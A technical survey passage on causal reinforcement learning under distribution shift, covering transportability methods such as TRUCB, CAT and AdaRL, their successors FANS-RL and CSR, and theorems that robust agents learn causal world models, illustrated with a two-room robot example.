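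These limits are sometimes enough to choose an action even when they don't determine the exact value. From the log alone, the chance of reaching the right room by staying in the left one lies between 0 and 0.5, which overlaps with the range for switching. But an engineer who knows that "stay" never moves the robot can set this chance to 0, and switching is then certain to be better.

Park and Lee's algorithm, TRUCB, first discards any action whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit. It then learns online with a standard method, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. TRUCB keeps this total within the limits from the sources. For example, if ten switches had produced six successes by round 100, the standard total would be about 1.56, although no success rate can exceed 1. TRUCB would instead use 0.89, the upper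 limit from the sources. Capping totals this way would waste fewer trials on actions with a low upper limit.

Park and Lee prove that the algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero, and they report simulations that agree. The 2026 paper corrects some of the graphical statements, algorithms and proofs from their earlier work and includes new or recomputed experiments, so its versions should take precedence. It also states that the guarantee holds only if the limits from the sources are valid. If the graph is wrong, TRUCB can discard the best action before trying it.

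### When the agent sees only a proxy for its situation

If an agent can see its situation fully, a change in how often each situation occurs does not change the best action in any of them, but it can when the agent sees only a proxy. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025) study this problem in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*. Their agent has an old dataset that records the true context z, the proxy w, the action x and the reward y, but in the target environment it sees only the proxy. They assume the distribution of contexts may change but the context still produces the proxy and the reward in the same way.

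The transport formula is p*(y | w, do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) × p*(z | w). The first factor comes from the old data, but the second does not carry over, because the same image can indicate a different room when the rooms' starting probabilities change.

Suppose the robot's camera shows the wrong room 20% of the time in both warehouses, and "switch" works 90% of the time. In the old warehouse, the robot starts in the left room with probability 0.7, so an image of the left room is correct 90% of the time and switching is sensible. In the new warehouse, the robot starts in the left room with probability 0.1. An image of the left room is now correct only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% of the time, so the robot should stay even when the camera shows the left room. Following the camera earns 0.81 per episode on average and always staying earns 0.9, so a robot that keeps its old rule loses an average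 of 0.09 per episode, however long it runs.

The robot can discover the new starting probability without seeing the true room. The camera shows left in 26% of episodes, and for a context and a proxy with two values each, Deng and colleagues derive

p*(left) = (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1.

The denominator is the difference between the camera's chance of showing left in the left room and its chance of showing left in the right room. If the camera were little better than a coin toss, this difference would be close to zero, and a small error in the 26% would cause a large error in the answer. The calculation also depends heavily on the absence of a selection node at the proxy, because it attributes any change in the camera to the rooms.

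In simulations with binary variables and with a linear Gaussian model, regret grew linearly with time for agents that reused the old relation between proxy and reward. Agents that learned from scratch did better in the long run. For images and other large proxies, Deng and colleagues replace the exact formula with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that infers hidden variables from data. On synthetic and partly synthetic datasets, this method learned more efficiently than agents with no earlier data and avoided the harm from naive transfer. But they measured regret here against an agent that knows the true context, which no agent limited to the proxy can be expected to match, so they compared total regret instead of its growth rate.

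### Confounded logs from two environments

In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) address a changed environment and a hidden confounder together. Their agent learns only from fixed datasets. The method, CAT ("causal-adjusted transportable"), has two versions, CAT-CCB for one-step confounded contextual bandits and CAT-CMDP for multi-step confounded MDPs.

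CAT-CMDP combines two source datasets through a side variable W, which affects the next state but which the action does not affect. For the robot, W could be whether the floor is wet. Suppose the log from the old warehouse comes from the same robot on a different mix of floors, and the log from the new warehouse comes from another make of robot on the right mix of floors. The formula for the target is

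P*(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_w P¹(s′ | s, w, do(a)) × P²(w | s).

In the old warehouse, "switch" succeeds 95% of the time on dry floors and 45% on wet ones, and 10% of floors are wet, so its average success rate is 0.9. In the other robot's log, 70% of floors in the new warehouse are wet. The predicted success rate there is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.6, although this robot has never been in the building. Rewards follow a similar formula.

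The first factor describes the effect of an action, which a confounded log does not supply directly. Liao and colleagues recover it with an instrument, a recorded variable that influences the action, has no connection to the confounder once the state is known, and affects the outcome only through the action. An example is a "hurry" message that a dispatcher sends to the operator at random. They look for a function of state, action and W whose average matches the average outcome for every value of the instrument.

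This requires several further assumptions:

- The side variable W is independent of the confounder, given the state.
- The instrument varies the actions enough for only one function to fit.
- Noise in the next state and in the reward does not depend on the action or on W, once the state and the confounder are known.
- The next state has a Gaussian distribution with known variance, and the unknown functions are linear in known features.
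- Both datasets cover the states and actions that the best target policy would visit, and the first also covers the target's values of W.

The condition on noise is easy to overlook, and the robot's battery violates it, because the charge matters when the robot switches but not when it stays. Suppose the operator always switches from the left room on a full battery after a "hurry" message and does so 60% of the time without one, but switches 20% of the time on a low battery either way. The robot then ends in the right room in 48% of episodes with the message and 30% without it. Writing h for the unknown chance of reaching the right room after each action, the instrument gives two equations:

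- With the message: 0.6 × h(switch) + 0.4 × h(stay) = 0.48
- Without it: 0.4 × h(switch) + 0.6 × h(stay) = 0.30

The solution is 0.84 for switching and −0.06 for staying, but the true values are 0.6 and 0. The negative probability shows that an assumption has failed. If both solved values had fallen between 0 and 1, the error could have gone unnoticed.

After estimating the model, CAT-CMDP keeps every version that fits the data reasonably well. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these versions, which makes the policy less likely to rely on actions that are rare in the logs.

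Under the assumptions above, Liao and colleagues prove that the policy's expected shortfall from the best target policy approaches zero with high probability. The rate depends on the size of the smaller dataset, and their bound on the shortfall halves when both datasets become about four times as large. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps and is larger when the instrument is weaker.

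One factor in the bound measures how well the first source covers the target's values of W. For the floors, this factor is 0.3² / 0.9 + 0.7² / 0.1 = 5, and the corresponding error grows with its square root. If only 1% of the old floors had been wet, the factor would be about 49. If none had been wet, it would be infinite and the bound would give no guarantee.

Liao and colleagues simulate a small model with known answers. In the bandit version, a hidden variable affects the action, the side variable and the reward. One source differs from the target in its mechanism for the side variable, the other differs in its reward mechanism, and both have different logging policies. They report that the results support the method. The simulation satisfies the causal assumptions by design, so it tests the estimation and the choice of policy. It can't show how often two real datasets differ from a target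 in these complementary ways.

### If nobody knows the diagram

All of these methods require someone to supply a diagram. This is a serious limitation, because an engineer who knows exactly which mechanisms differ has already solved much of the problem. Bareinboim and Pearl acknowledge that their analysis assumes enough structural knowledge to draw the diagram, and suggest that algorithms for discovering causal graphs might help when that knowledge is missing.

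Such algorithms often find a family of graphs that fit the data equally well. Park and Lee (2026) show how a bandit agent can work with the whole family. Their search finds the sets of variables that could be the best to set in at least one compatible graph, so the agent can ignore all other sets without knowing which graph is correct. They develop this result separately from their limits for data from other environments, but an agent in a new environment may well face both problems. An agent can also learn from several environments what varies between them, as models with learned change factors do, or look for a policy that relies only on relations that stay the same.

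An engineer with a few candidate diagrams can also calculate the answer under each. Suppose it is unclear whether the operator could see the battery light. If the operator could not see it, the log is free of this confounder and the success rate is 0.78. Otherwise, the success rate is between 0.39 and 0.89. This wider range covers both cases, and switching from the left room is the better action at every value in it. However, the range is reliable only if one of the candidate diagrams is correct, and none of them would be if the log came from a different motor.

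An engineer can test some of the claims behind a diagram. A diagram with a single selection node, at the next state, implies that the camera responds to each room in the same way in both warehouses and that the starting rooms have the same distribution. A temporary floor sensor in the new warehouse would be enough to check both. Checking the claim about rewards also requires some recorded payments there. If two sources are supposed to share a mechanism, the engineer can compare them before collecting any data from the target.

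Suppose the engineer has missed that the camera in the new warehouse shows the wrong room 20% of the time. The value computed from the diagram is 0.72, but the true value is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.60. Using rewards alone, the engineer would need about 116 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With the floor sensor, the engineer could detect the camera error from the first wrong image, which would appear after five episodes on average.

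Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Twenty episodes without a wrong image are still compatible with an error rate of up to 14% at the 95% level, which would lower the policy's value to about 0.64. In confounded logs, recorded rates can also differ when the mechanism is the same, as they did for the two operators. A fair comparison therefore needs actions set independently of the hidden cause.

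## Learned models that store each change separately

Drawing a selection diagram requires knowing which mechanisms differ between environments. An agent with data from several environments can try to learn this instead. It fits one model to all of them. Most of the model's parameters are shared, and the rest are change factors, low-dimensional variables that each describe how one mechanism differs between environments. The two-room robot could have one factor for how often "switch" succeeds, one for the camera's error rate and one for which room earns the reward.

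Keeping the factors separate reduces what the agent has to learn. Ten motors, ten cameras and two reward rules make 200 environments, but the agent needs to learn only 22 settings, one for each motor, camera and reward rule. Suppose a robot has trained with a weak motor and a clean camera, and with a strong motor and a dirty camera. If the mechanisms change independently, it already has the settings it needs for a weak motor and a dirty camera.

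Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a method in *AdaRL*, and FANS-RL and CSR later built on it. Some earlier methods, such as CAVIA and PEARL (both 2019), also adapt to a new task by adjusting a small set of numbers, but they don't represent the change in each mechanism separately.

### AdaRL's equations

AdaRL models a POMDP whose state s consists of several variables. With a for the action, three kinds of equation produce the next value of each state variable i, the observation o and the reward r:

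```
s′ᵢ = fᵢ( c[s→i] ⊙ s,  c[a→i] · a,  c[θ→i] ⊙ θˢ,  noise )
o   = g ( c[s→o] ⊙ s,  c[θ→o] · θᵒ,  noise )
r   = h ( c[s→r] ⊙ s,  c[a→r] · a,  c[θ→r] · θʳ,  noise )
```

The functions f, g and h are the same in every environment. Each c is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a 1 keeps an input and a 0 removes it. Together the masks encode the causal graph. For example, if c[a→i] is 0, the graph has no arrow from the action to state variable i.

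AdaRL represents all differences between environments with the change factors θˢ for the dynamics, θᵒ for the observation and θʳ for the reward. These factors stay constant within an environment. AdaRL has no factor for the distribution of initial states or for policy implementation, so it covers three of the five shifts.

The masks are also the same in every environment. They have to include an arrow if it exists in any training environment, and a change factor can then switch it off in environments where it is absent. A change factor can't later add an arrow that was missing from all the training environments.

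In these equations, the reward depends on the state before the action, but the two-room robot's reward depends on the room it ends up in. A weaker motor would therefore look partly like a reward shift, as it could in DARLING's reward series. One remedy is to reward the robot one step later, for the room in which it begins that step.

### Selecting what the policy needs

A model of images may contain many state variables that make no difference to the reward. Huang and colleagues select the useful ones with a recursive rule:

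1. Keep every state variable that has an arrow to the reward.
2. Keep every state variable that has an arrow to a variable already kept, and repeat until nothing new qualifies.
3. Keep every change factor that has an arrow to the reward or to a kept state variable.

Suppose the robot's state consists of its room, its battery charge and a lamp. The rule keeps the room because it determines the reward. It also keeps the charge, which has an arrow to the room because it affects whether the robot succeeds in switching rooms. It drops the lamp, which affects only the camera image. Among the change factors, the rule keeps the motor's reliability and which room gives the reward, and drops the lamp's failure rate and the camera's error rate.

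Huang and colleagues prove that the selected variables and factors are "minimal and sufficient" for learning a policy, provided that the independences in the data match those in the graph. The best action need not depend on each of them, however, so the set is not always minimal in that sense. In the robot example, the rule keeps the motor's reliability because it affects how much reward the robot receives, but the best action is to switch from the left room and stay in the right one whether a switch succeeds 90% of the time or 10%.

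The reward factor does change the best action. Suppose the owner rewards reaching the right room in half of the training environments and the left room in the other half. Every policy that doesn't receive this factor earns 0.5 on average over one-step episodes, because each room is rewarded in half of the environments. A policy that receives the factor can head for the rewarded room. It earns 0.93 when that is the right room and 0.97 when it is the left, for an average of 0.95.

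### Training and transfer

To learn the model, Huang and colleagues use a variational autoencoder with memory. One part infers the hidden state from past images, actions and rewards, and the other reproduces the data from that state. Training maximizes

L = L_rec + L_pred − L_KL − L_reg.

- L_rec measures how well the model reproduces the current image and the reward that follows.
- L_pred measures how well it predicts the next image and the reward after that.
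- L_KL is the gap between the states inferred from the data and the states that the transition equation predicts. Subtracting it pushes the inferred states to follow the transition equation.
- L_reg is a penalty on the arrows in the masks and on differences between the change factors of different environments, in keeping with the assumption of sparse mechanism shift.

The masks and change factors are parameters of this objective, so training adjusts them along with the networks. Huang and colleagues prove that data can determine the graph when the agent observes the states themselves. The data come from an agent that acts at random in each source environment. Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, then trains a policy in all the source environments at once. The policy's inputs are the selected state variables and change factors.

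In the target environment, the agent records a few runs and adjusts only the change factors until the model fits those runs. The policy network keeps its weights and behaves differently because one of its inputs has a new value.

A few runs can be enough because there is so little to estimate. If the robot's motor now succeeds 60% of the time, fifty switches give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.07, but they would be very little data for retraining a network.

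### Cartpole with 50 target samples

Cartpole is a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Huang and colleagues trained on gravity settings of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, then tested at 15, within that range, and at 55, outside it. They did the same with the mass of the cart. The table gives mean final scores and standard deviations over 30 random seeds, with 50 samples from the target environment and the true states as input. The pooled baseline learns one fixed model from all the source data, and the oracle trains entirely in the target environment.

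| Target | Pooled baseline | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity 15 | 1098.5 ± 472.1 | 1940.5 ± 841.7 | 2217.6 ± 981.5 | 2486.1 ± 369.7 |
| Gravity 55 | 204.6 ± 39.8 | 439.5 ± 157.8 | 508.3 ± 138.2 | 693.9 ± 100.6 |
| Mass 1.0 | 748.5 ± 342.8 | 1946.2 ± 496.5 | 2260.2 ± 682.8 | 2678.2 ± 630.5 |
| Mass 5.5 | 371.0 ± 92.5 | 874.5 ± 290.8 | 1001.7 ± 273.3 | 1405.6 ± 368.0 |
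| Gravity and mass, both inside the range | 365.0 ± 144.5 | 1157.4 ± 578.5 | 1428.4 ± 495.6 | 1984.2 ± 871.3 |
| Gravity and mass, both outside | 336.9 ± 139.6 | 596.0 ± 184.3 | 689.4 ± 272.5 | 939.4 ± 270.5 |

AdaRL reaches 89% of the oracle's score at a gravity of 15 and 73% at 55. Its raw score falls much further, from 2217.6 to 508.3, but most of the drop is due to the task getting harder, since the oracle's score also falls steeply.

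The scores vary widely. At a gravity of 15, the full AdaRL method scores 14% more than the version without masks, but the difference is not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Its lead over CAVIA (1603.0) and PEARL (1647.4), which also adapt to the target, is not significant at that gravity either. The masks improve scores significantly in the other five rows, so the evidence for learning the graph is reasonably good overall.

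Fifty samples seem to capture most of the available benefit. At a gravity of 15, AdaRL scored 1943.2 with 20 target samples and 2365.1 with 10,000. The learned factor was close to a linear function of the true gravity, although the model had no access to the gravity values. For mass, the relation was curved but monotonic.

The test favours AdaRL in two ways. Each target varied the same quantity that had varied in training, so the agent never faced an unfamiliar kind of change. The researchers also chose the number of dimensions in the change factors to suit the task, using one in Cartpole and one to three in Pong. An operator who doesn't know what will change has to guess this number.

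Huang and colleagues also bound the error in predicting a state's value in a new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The part of the bound that depends on the number of source environments, n, is at least √[log(2n/δ) / (2(n − 1))], where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With five environments and δ = 0.05, it is at least 0.81, which guarantees very little. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 500 environments. The case for AdaRL with so few environments therefore depends on the experiments.

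In Pong, the agent saw only images. Huang and colleagues rotated the screen by 0° or 180° in training, then by 90° or 270° in the target. With 50 samples, AdaRL scored 18.97 at 90°, about the same as the oracle (18.65), and 15.75 at 270°, where the oracle scored 19.86. Huang and colleagues count the rotation as a change in the dynamics, which makes sense if the state records positions on the screen, because the ball and the paddle then move in new directions. If the state recorded positions in the game, the same rotation would be an observation shift.

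AdaRL needed more data to adapt to new reward rules in Pong. In one test, the number of points depended on where the ball hit the paddle, and the target rule was outside the training range. AdaRL scored 29.92 with 50 samples, 36.52 with 10,000 and 41.25 with 50,000, compared with 41.36 for the oracle.

### Factors that change over time

AdaRL's change factors are constant within an environment, which doesn't suit a motor that weakens from day to day. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces FANS-RL, which lets the factors change over time. It adds an equation that computes each factor from the previous values and noise, θₜ = g(θₜ₋₁, noise), with separate factors for the dynamics and the reward. The basic method has no observation factor because it assumes that the agent sees the true state.

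An agent that learns how a factor evolves can anticipate the next change. Suppose the owner pays for the right-hand room in one episode and the left-hand room in the next, and keeps alternating. A robot that always goes to the room the owner paid for last time earns an average of 0.05 per episode, because it is always one change behind, while a robot that has learned the alternation earns 0.95.

FANS-RL estimates the factors with a network that has a memory of past states, actions and rewards. It keeps updating both the model and the policy while the agent acts, whereas AdaRL's policy stays fixed after training. If changes are gradual, the last estimate from one episode becomes the starting point for the next. If they are abrupt, the method updates the factors only when a change happens, and it must be given the times of the changes. An operator who doesn't know those times would need one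 of the detectors described earlier, with its false alarms and delays.

Feng and colleagues tested FANS-RL on four tasks with simulated robots. In HalfCheetah, they varied the wind and the target speed, sometimes along a sine wave. In Minitaur, they varied a four-legged robot's mass and target speed. The other two tasks used a robot arm with a moving target. FANS-RL generally achieved higher returns than the competing methods, which store all changes in one shared vector or adapt by other means. When the arm had to insert a peg using camera images, FANS-RL's best average return over ten runs was 18.01, compared with 12.45 for ZeUS, the next best method. Comparing final returns would be more informative, because using the best value each method reached favors methods with unstable results.

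FANS-RL's experiments test the value of separate storage more directly than AdaRL's Cartpole tests, in which only the dynamics or the images changed. On HalfCheetah, FANS-RL's advantage was larger when several conditions, such as wind, gravity and target speed, changed together. When Feng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the factored representation reduced performance most. Using separate networks to infer the two kinds of factor helped when both dynamics and reward changed.

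FANS-RL still depends on having encountered the relevant kind of change. Feng and colleagues expect a model that has learned to handle changes in gravity to do poorly when the wind changes, because it fixes early on which arrows the graph contains. They offer no guarantee of how well the agent adapts, and learning the graph takes so much computation that the method is limited to fairly small problems.

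### When the model lacks a variable

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case in which no setting of the existing factors fits the new environment. In CoinRun, for example, easy levels contain only a few stationary obstacles, while harder ones have enemies that attack. A model trained on the easy levels has no variables for the enemies.

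Their method, CSR, takes each new task through three steps:

1. Adjust only the change factors, then measure the error in predicting the next image. If it is below a threshold, keep the model and the policy and use the new factors.
2. Otherwise, add state variables and train the new parts of the model. The policy also gains new parts, and further training updates all of it.
3. Remove variables that have no effect in the current task, but keep them available for later ones.

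The threshold is the model's final prediction error on the first task, so nobody has to choose it by hand, but a noisier environment can push the error above it even when no variable is missing. Suppose the robot's model predicts whether a switch from the left room will succeed. With a success rate of 0.9, the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which becomes the threshold. If the motor weakens and the success rate falls to 0.6, even a perfectly adjusted model has an error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. CSR would then add variables, although updating the success rate would be enough. Cartpole doesn't expose this problem because its physics is deterministic.

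Yang and colleagues ran four Cartpole tasks in sequence. The first was the standard game. The second changed gravity and the cart's mass, the third added friction that varied with the colour of the track, and the fourth allowed pushes of new strengths. The table gives mean scores over five runs, out of a maximum of 500. Dreamer learns a world model without a causal graph or change factors.

| Method | Standard game | New gravity and mass | Friction | New actions |
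|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 500.0 | 397.6 | 311.6 | 356.3 |
| AdaRL | 500.0 | 468.0 | 410.0 | 407.5 |
| CSR | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |

AdaRL came closest to CSR when only gravity and mass changed, the case it was designed for. CSR needed 2,000 steps of data to adapt to the second task, 4,000 for the third and 10,000 for the fourth. AdaRL needed 4,000 for the second and did not adapt fully to the last two within the limit. Scores were capped at 500, so they don't measure how much better CSR might be.

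CSR had the highest mean score in each of five Atari games with changing modes and difficulty levels. AdaRL scored higher than Dreamer in Alien but slightly lower in the other four. These differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that change factors alone helped little in these games. CSR did better with its masks than without them, as AdaRL did in Cartpole.

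CSR's results depend heavily on how many variables it adds. The best version searches for this number by training models of several sizes, which takes a long time. CSR also treats conditions as fixed within each task, so it doesn't cover the gradual changes that Feng and colleagues designed FANS-RL to handle.

### Whether an observation shift changes the best policy

AdaRL's selection rule never keeps the observation factor, because no arrow leads from it to the reward. Huang and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy stays the same when only the observation function changes. They give the example of Cartpole in new colours and treat image noise the same way.

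The conclusion is correct for a policy that acts on the true state. A robot in the left room should switch, however bad its camera is. But a robot that has only the camera can't follow such a policy. If the camera shows the wrong room 40% of the time, following it earns

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.57.

Always switching still earns 0.66, so the best policy over observations has changed. When the camera shows the right room, the robot is in the left one with probability 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61, so it should switch. Following a camera with error rate e earns 0.93 − 0.9e, which is less than 0.66 once e exceeds 0.3. The claim seems plausible in the example of a new colour scheme because a scheme that leaves every object recognizable is like a change that keeps e at zero.

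One could defend the claim by letting the policy act on beliefs. In a one-step episode, the robot should switch whenever its belief that it is in the left room is above 0.5, whatever the camera's error rate. The error rate then matters only for computing the belief from the image. This fits Huang and colleagues' remark that they need the observation factor to estimate the model but not to optimize the policy.

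However, AdaRL gives its policy a single state drawn at random from the belief, rather than the belief itself. With a 40% error rate, a robot that computes its belief correctly but treats the drawn room as the true one earns only 0.56. The robot could learn to switch regardless of the drawn room if its policy received the camera's error rate, but the selection rule removes this input. A single policy for both clean and dirty cameras must then respond to a drawn "right" the same way, although staying is best with the clean camera and switching is best with the dirty one.

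A policy over beliefs can still depend on the camera's error rate when the robot can choose whether to gather information. Suppose the robot starts without an image, believes with probability 0.7 that it is in the left room, and can take an image for a reward penalty of 0.05. With a 20% error rate, taking the image and following it earns 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, which is better than the 0.66 from switching at once. With a 40% error rate, the robot would switch whatever the image showed, so taking it earns 0.66 − 0.05 = 0.61, and switching at once is better.

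AdaRL still coped well with noisy images in practice. On Cartpole with 50 target samples, it scored 7817.4 at a noise variance of 0.5 and 3640.9 at 2.75, while the pooled baseline scored about 1000 at both. The oracle, which trained in each target, scored 8640.5 and 4465.2. More noise lowered even the oracle's score, but we can't tell from these scores whether the best policy also changed. Part of AdaRL's success may come from the network that infers the state. In the paper's description, this network receives all the change factors, but in the pseudocode it receives only the selected ones, which would leave out the noise level.

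CSR's selection rule is more cautious than AdaRL's because it also keeps variables that affect only the observation. It treats change factors the same way, so the policy can receive a camera's error rate as an input. This removes the obstacle in AdaRL, though Yang and colleagues don't present it as a correction.

In Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2026 planning framework, the agent keeps a joint belief over the state and the possible shifts, whereas AdaRL uses a single estimate of each change factor. The state includes the observed variables, so the framework treats a faulty camera like a faulty motor, as a change in one state variable's mechanism.

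Suppose the robot thinks its camera is equally likely to be clean, with no errors, or dirty, with a 40% error rate. If the first image shows the right room, there are three possibilities:

| Room and camera | Prior × chance of this image | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Right room, clean camera | 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Right room, dirty camera | 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Left room, dirty camera | 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 | 0.37 |

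The robot should stay if only one step remains, because it is probably in the right room. If it stays and the next image shows the left room, the camera must be dirty, since "stay" never moves the robot. The two images cancel out, so its belief that it is in the left room returns to 0.7 and it should switch.

In an ordinary POMDP, the best achievable value is the highest of a set of linear functions of the belief. For example, with one step left and belief b in the left room, switching earns 0.1 + 0.8b and staying earns 1 − b, so the best value is the higher of these two lines, which cross at b = 0.5. Longer horizons add more lines, and standard planning methods work by storing them. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value keeps this form when the belief also covers unknown shifts, so the same methods apply.

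The result is theoretical, and the belief can become very large. If each mechanism has three possible settings, five mechanisms give 3⁵ = 243 possible environments, and even the two-room robot would have to track 486 combinations. The planner also needs the set of possible shifts in advance, whereas AdaRL learns from data how its source environments differ.

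## Whether an agent that copes with shifts must have a causal model

AdaRL and its successors are designed to include a causal model. Many other agents, such as those trained with PPO, have no built-in causal model but may still do well in new environments after training in varied ones. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design.

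### Regret and causal influence diagrams

"Nearly as well as possible" means low regret. An agent's regret in an environment is the expected utility of the best policy there minus that of the agent's own policy. When the camera shows the wrong room 40% of the time, the two-room robot earns 0.57 by following it but could earn 0.66 by always switching, so its regret is 0.09. An agent can have zero regret even when its reward falls. When the motor's success rate drops to 0.5, the robot earns only 0.65, but no other policy does better, so its regret is zero.

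A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node: chance variables, which the environment produces, a decision, which the agent makes, and a utility, which the agent tries to maximize. Here is one for a single step of the robot, with the battery from the operator's log:

```
S  ──>  O  - ->  A
B  ──>  M
S, M, A  ──>  R
```

The dashed arrow marks the information available to the agent. B is the battery's charge, and M is whether the motor would respond if the robot tried to switch. With M as a separate variable, the action affects only the reward, and affects it directly.

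The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any chance variable that in turn affects the utility.
- The best policy depends on how the chance variables are distributed. Otherwise one policy would be best everywhere, and the agent could ignore its environment.
- The diagram includes every common cause of its variables, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the chance variables.

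A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing or reversing it. Hiding an input from the agent also counts. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random. The agent receives a description of the shift, which makes its task easier, so the result also covers agents that cope without one. Richens and Everitt leave out changes to the utility function and to the agent's decision, so the result does not cover reward shifts or policy-implementation shifts.

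Under these assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. The result is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The result holds for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its mean. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with small regret.

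### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for working out the causal model from what the agent does under chosen shifts. The procedure requires knowing the utility function and the list of variables, but not the graph or the probabilities.

Suppose an experimenter covers the robot's camera and fixes the battery at full. With probability q, the robot starts in the left room with its own motor. Otherwise it starts in the right room with a motor that always works. The robot knows q but not which case it is in. If its own motor succeeds with probability m, switching earns q × m and staying earns 1 − q. A robot with no regret therefore changes from staying to switching at q = 1 / (1 + m), and the experimenter can find m by watching for the change:

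1. With a full battery, the robot changes at q = 0.526, so m = 1 / 0.526 − 1 = 0.9.
2. With a low battery, it changes at 0.769, so m = 0.3. The battery affects the motor, and the graph needs an arrow from B to M.
3. With the battery left alone, it changes at 0.625, so the average success rate is 0.6. This lies halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, so the battery is full half the time.
4. The experimenter now fixes the battery at full, uncovers the camera, and makes it show "left" whenever the robot starts in the right room. If the camera shows the left room correctly with probability c, a robot that sees "left" changes at q = 1 / (1 + 0.9c). A change at 0.526 means a perfect camera, and a change at 0.581 means that c is 0.8.

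The general proof likewise starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the intuition as an induction. To control the utility, the agent must account for what affects it, then for what affects those causes, and so on.

Regret makes the experimenter's estimates less precise. If the robot may lose up to 0.05, it could change its choice at any q between 0.5 and 0.553 in the first step, so the experimenter can only place m between 0.81 and 1. The experimenter could then miss the arrow from B to M if a low battery reduced the success rate only from 0.9 to 0.85.

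Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. The procedure had to recover the direction of causation and the joint distribution from the decisions alone. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, it still found the correct direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

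The experiment trained no agents. It simulated their decisions by calculating the best option in each environment and choosing at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. The results therefore support the recovery procedure, including its tolerance for imperfect agents, but provide no evidence about how robust trained agents are.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to agents that already have low regret under all these shifts, and ordinary training may not produce such an agent. The CoinRun agents don't qualify, because they missed the coin when it was moved. Richens and Everitt point out that training cannot produce a robust agent if the training data don't determine the causal model. For example, data on features and labels from a single environment generally don't show whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Without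 further assumptions, no learning method can then guarantee low regret after every change to the features or the labels.

Robustness to a few shifts requires much less. When the camera is accurate, the robot's usual policy has zero regret for every starting distribution and every motor, so nobody could infer the motor's success rate from that policy. Covering the camera doesn't reveal the rate either, because the robot should then switch whenever the left room is more probable than the right, regardless of the motor. The experimenter needed an unusual shift in which the starting room and the motor changed together.

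This also limits how well we can predict an agent's behaviour after a shift from its ordinary behaviour. Two robots that estimate the motor's success rate at 0.9 and 0.5 would act identically in everyday use, but in the experiment above, with q = 0.6, only one would switch.

The theorem also does not show that the network contains a causal model. It shows that the policy carries the same information as the model, in the sense that one can calculate the model from the agent's responses to many shifts. A lookup table with the best policy for every shift would also carry this information, although nothing in it resembles a graph. Evidence about a network's internals has to come from other sources. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that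 representation, the network's predictions changed to match.

Whether the lookup table has a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of model, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one.

### Agents that act over several steps

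The assumption that the decision does not affect the environment excludes most sequential problems. Richens and Everitt mention in a footnote that one can avoid this formally by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision and the total reward as the utility. For the robot, this moves the rule for how actions change rooms into the utility function, which the experimenter already knows. The procedure can then recover how often the motor works, but not the rule.

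Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from the choices of optimal agents and can use anything an experimenter already knows about the graph. They demonstrate it with single agents and with several agents that share an environment.

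Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the many shifts with many goals. Their agent acts in one fixed, fully observed environment with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other. It receives a goal made up of as many as n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

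√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the robot's success rate of 0.9 and a δ of 0.1, the limit is 0.14 when n is 11 and 0.045 when n is 101. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The limit is weak for rare transitions, because a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

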